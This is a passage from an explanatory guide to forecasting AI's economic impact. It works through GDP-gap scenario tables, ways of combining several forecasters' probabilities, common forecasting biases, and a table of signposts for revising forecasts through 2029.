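| Moderate | 80 / 19 / 1 | 55 / 40 / 5 | 35 / 50 / 15 |
| Rapid | 55 / 40 / 5 | 25 / 45 / 30 | 10 / 40 / 50 |

Combining these with three views of AI progress gives nine average GDP gaps:

| Chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress | Slow response | Original example | Fast response |
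|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 35 / 5 | 2.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| 39 / 47 / 14 | 3.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 15 / 45 / 40 | 4.0% | 8.6% | 12.8% |

In the middle column, going from the most cautious view of AI to the boldest adds about 4 points. In the middle row, going from the slow response to the fast one adds nearly 6. The economy's response therefore matters somewhat more here than the pace of AI. That result agrees with Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree mainly about what a given level of AI would do, although a different choice of ranges could reverse it. The probability of extreme change varies even more than the average, from 0.6 percent in the top left case to 27 percent in the bottom right.

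In step 2, the average gap is most sensitive to the 5 percent chance of extreme change under moderate progress, though most people would probably focus on the 30 percent in the bottom row, for rapid progress. Moving one percentage point from substantial to extreme change adds 0.11 points to the average gap in the moderate-progress row but only 0.03 in the rapid-progress row, because moderate progress is more than three times as likely.

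### Combining several people's forecasts

The 39, 47 and 14 percent are averages of 69 economists' answers, and combining the answers in other ways would have given different numbers. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of rapid progress at 1, 10 and 40 percent. The average is 17 percent, but the median, or middle answer, is 10 percent.

Another method is to average the log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), which here gives 1/99, 1/9 and 2/3. Averaging the logarithms of these odds has the same effect as multiplying the odds and taking the cube root:

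(1/99 × 1/9 × 2/3)^(1/3) = 0.091

Odds of 0.091 correspond to a probability of 8.3 percent.

These methods differ most in how they treat extreme answers. If the lowest forecaster had said 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the average would barely change, the median would stay the same, and the log-odds method would give 4 percent instead of 8.3 percent. The log-odds method's sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has a good reason to be so sure, but harmful if the answer was careless.

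*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine forecasts depends on where they come from. Averaging is correct if one forecaster has the right model and nobody knows which. If two forecasters started from the same probability and then found independent evidence, the correct method is to multiply their odds and divide by the starting odds, which would otherwise be counted twice. For forecasts of 30 and 80 percent, averaging gives 55 percent, while the second method gives 63 percent if both forecasters started at 50 percent.

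The starting probability can greatly change the result of combining two forecasts. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25 percent. If they started at 50 percent, both found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10 percent. If they started at 10 percent, both found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50 percent. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) also warns that adding log odds without removing the shared starting point counts it twice. People who forecast AI mostly look at the same charts, so multiplying their odds would usually make the result far too confident.

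For a set of scenarios, averaging the probabilities has the practical advantage that the results always sum to 100 percent. The economists' medians of 38.3, 50 and 10 percent sum to 98.3. Averaging log odds has the same problem. In another example from the essay, three experts each give 50 percent to a different outcome and 25 percent to each of the other two. The log-odds method gives each outcome 32.5 percent, so the total is less than 100 percent even though one of the three must happen. Rescaling the figures corrects the total, but then the probability of one outcome depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

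On single yes-or-no questions, the median often does better than the average. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of the first 30 forecasts for each question in its sample was generally more accurate. Commenters on the essay also cite data from Metaculus in which medians and averaged log odds beat plain averages. The difference can be tiny, though. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a test of an AI forecasting system, the median of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1138 and the average 0.1140. Both were much better than a single forecast.

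Using the economists' medians (rescaled to sum to 100) instead of their averages lowers the average GDP gap in the worked example from 5.8 to 5.5 percent. Step 2 deserves much more attention than this choice.

### Common mistakes

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. Strong productivity growth usually comes with strong GDP growth, since both depend on how much the economy produces. If the forecaster in step 5 used the chances of 5, 50 and 90 percent for productivity and again for GDP, the probability of extreme change would rise to 42 percent and that of modest change would fall to 1 percent, almost entirely because of one event.

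The forecaster should instead estimate how likely strong GDP growth is in each scenario, given that productivity growth is already known to be strong. If those probabilities are 80, 85 and 95 percent, the probability of extreme change rises only from 25 to 28 percent.

The list of scenarios can also influence the probabilities people assign. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* shows that people are biased towards giving each listed event an equal share, seemingly because they start from equal shares and adjust too little. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the finding but suggests that the effect depends more on context than expected.

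With three scenarios, an equal share is 33 percent, so the bias raises small probabilities most. Suppose each answer is a mixture of 80 percent real belief and 20 percent equal shares (invented weights). Someone who answers 14 percent then really believes

(14 − 0.2 × 33.3) / 0.8 = 9.2

or about 9 percent. One way to check for this bias is to divide the future differently. A forecaster might give rapid progress 14 percent, but then give a total of 20 percent to "rapid progress with capable robots" and "rapid progress without them". The extra six points come from the way the question divides the future.

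People also assign too little probability to outcomes that are not on their list. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined charts of the possible causes of a failure, such as the reasons a car might not start. When a chart omits some causes, people should add the probability of those causes to "all other causes", but they add only part of it.

The worked example has this weakness, because GDP is above the no-AI path in all three economic scenarios. It omits a war over Taiwan, a financial crisis after AI investment collapses, and a disaster caused by AI. Assigning a 5 percent probability to such outcomes lowers the probabilities of the three scenarios to 59.4, 29.0 and 6.6 percent. If GDP were 10 percent below the no-AI path in those cases, the average gap would fall from 5.8 to 5.0 percent.

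### Signs to watch

A sign is useful if its expected value differs clearly between scenarios. Economists expect workers to use generative AI for 8 percent of work hours in 2030 if progress is slow, 13 percent if it is moderate and 24 percent if it is rapid. For the same scenarios, they forecast a labour share of 55, 54 and 52 percent and unemployment of 5, 5 and 6 percent. Data on AI use should therefore change a forecast of AI progress much more than a small change in unemployment should.

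Forecasters can decide in advance how much a particular development would change their forecasts. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments similarly decide in advance which developments would change their plans. For example, planners who assumed slow progress should revise their plans if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own.

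A result that everyone expects should change the probabilities little if it happens and a lot if it doesn't. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and METR's trend both point to AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, so reaching that level by then should barely change the probabilities. If AI still couldn't do this at the end of 2028, both forecasts would have been too optimistic.

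The thresholds and dates below are judgement calls. "Up" and "down" refer to the probability of the outcome named.

| When | Sign | If it appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | Workers use generative AI for at least 11 percent of work hours, up from 5.3 percent in August 2026 | Substantial and extreme change up | Modest change up |
| End of 2027 | AI matches top human researchers on AI research tasks | Rapid progress up sharply | Rapid progress down slightly |
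| End of 2027 | AI completes most software projects of several weeks on its own | Rapid progress up, slow progress down | Little change |
| During 2028 | Official figures put TFP growth in 2027 at 2.5 percent or more | Extreme change up | Extreme change down |
| End of 2028 | AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success | Little change | Slow progress up sharply |
| During 2029 | TFP growth averaged at least 2 percent over 2027 and 2028 | Substantial and extreme change up | Modest change up |
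| Any year | Companies cut spending on AI chips by a third or more | Slow progress up | Little change |
| Any year | Unemployment rises among office workers but not among others | Substantial and extreme change up | Little change, since wages may fall instead |
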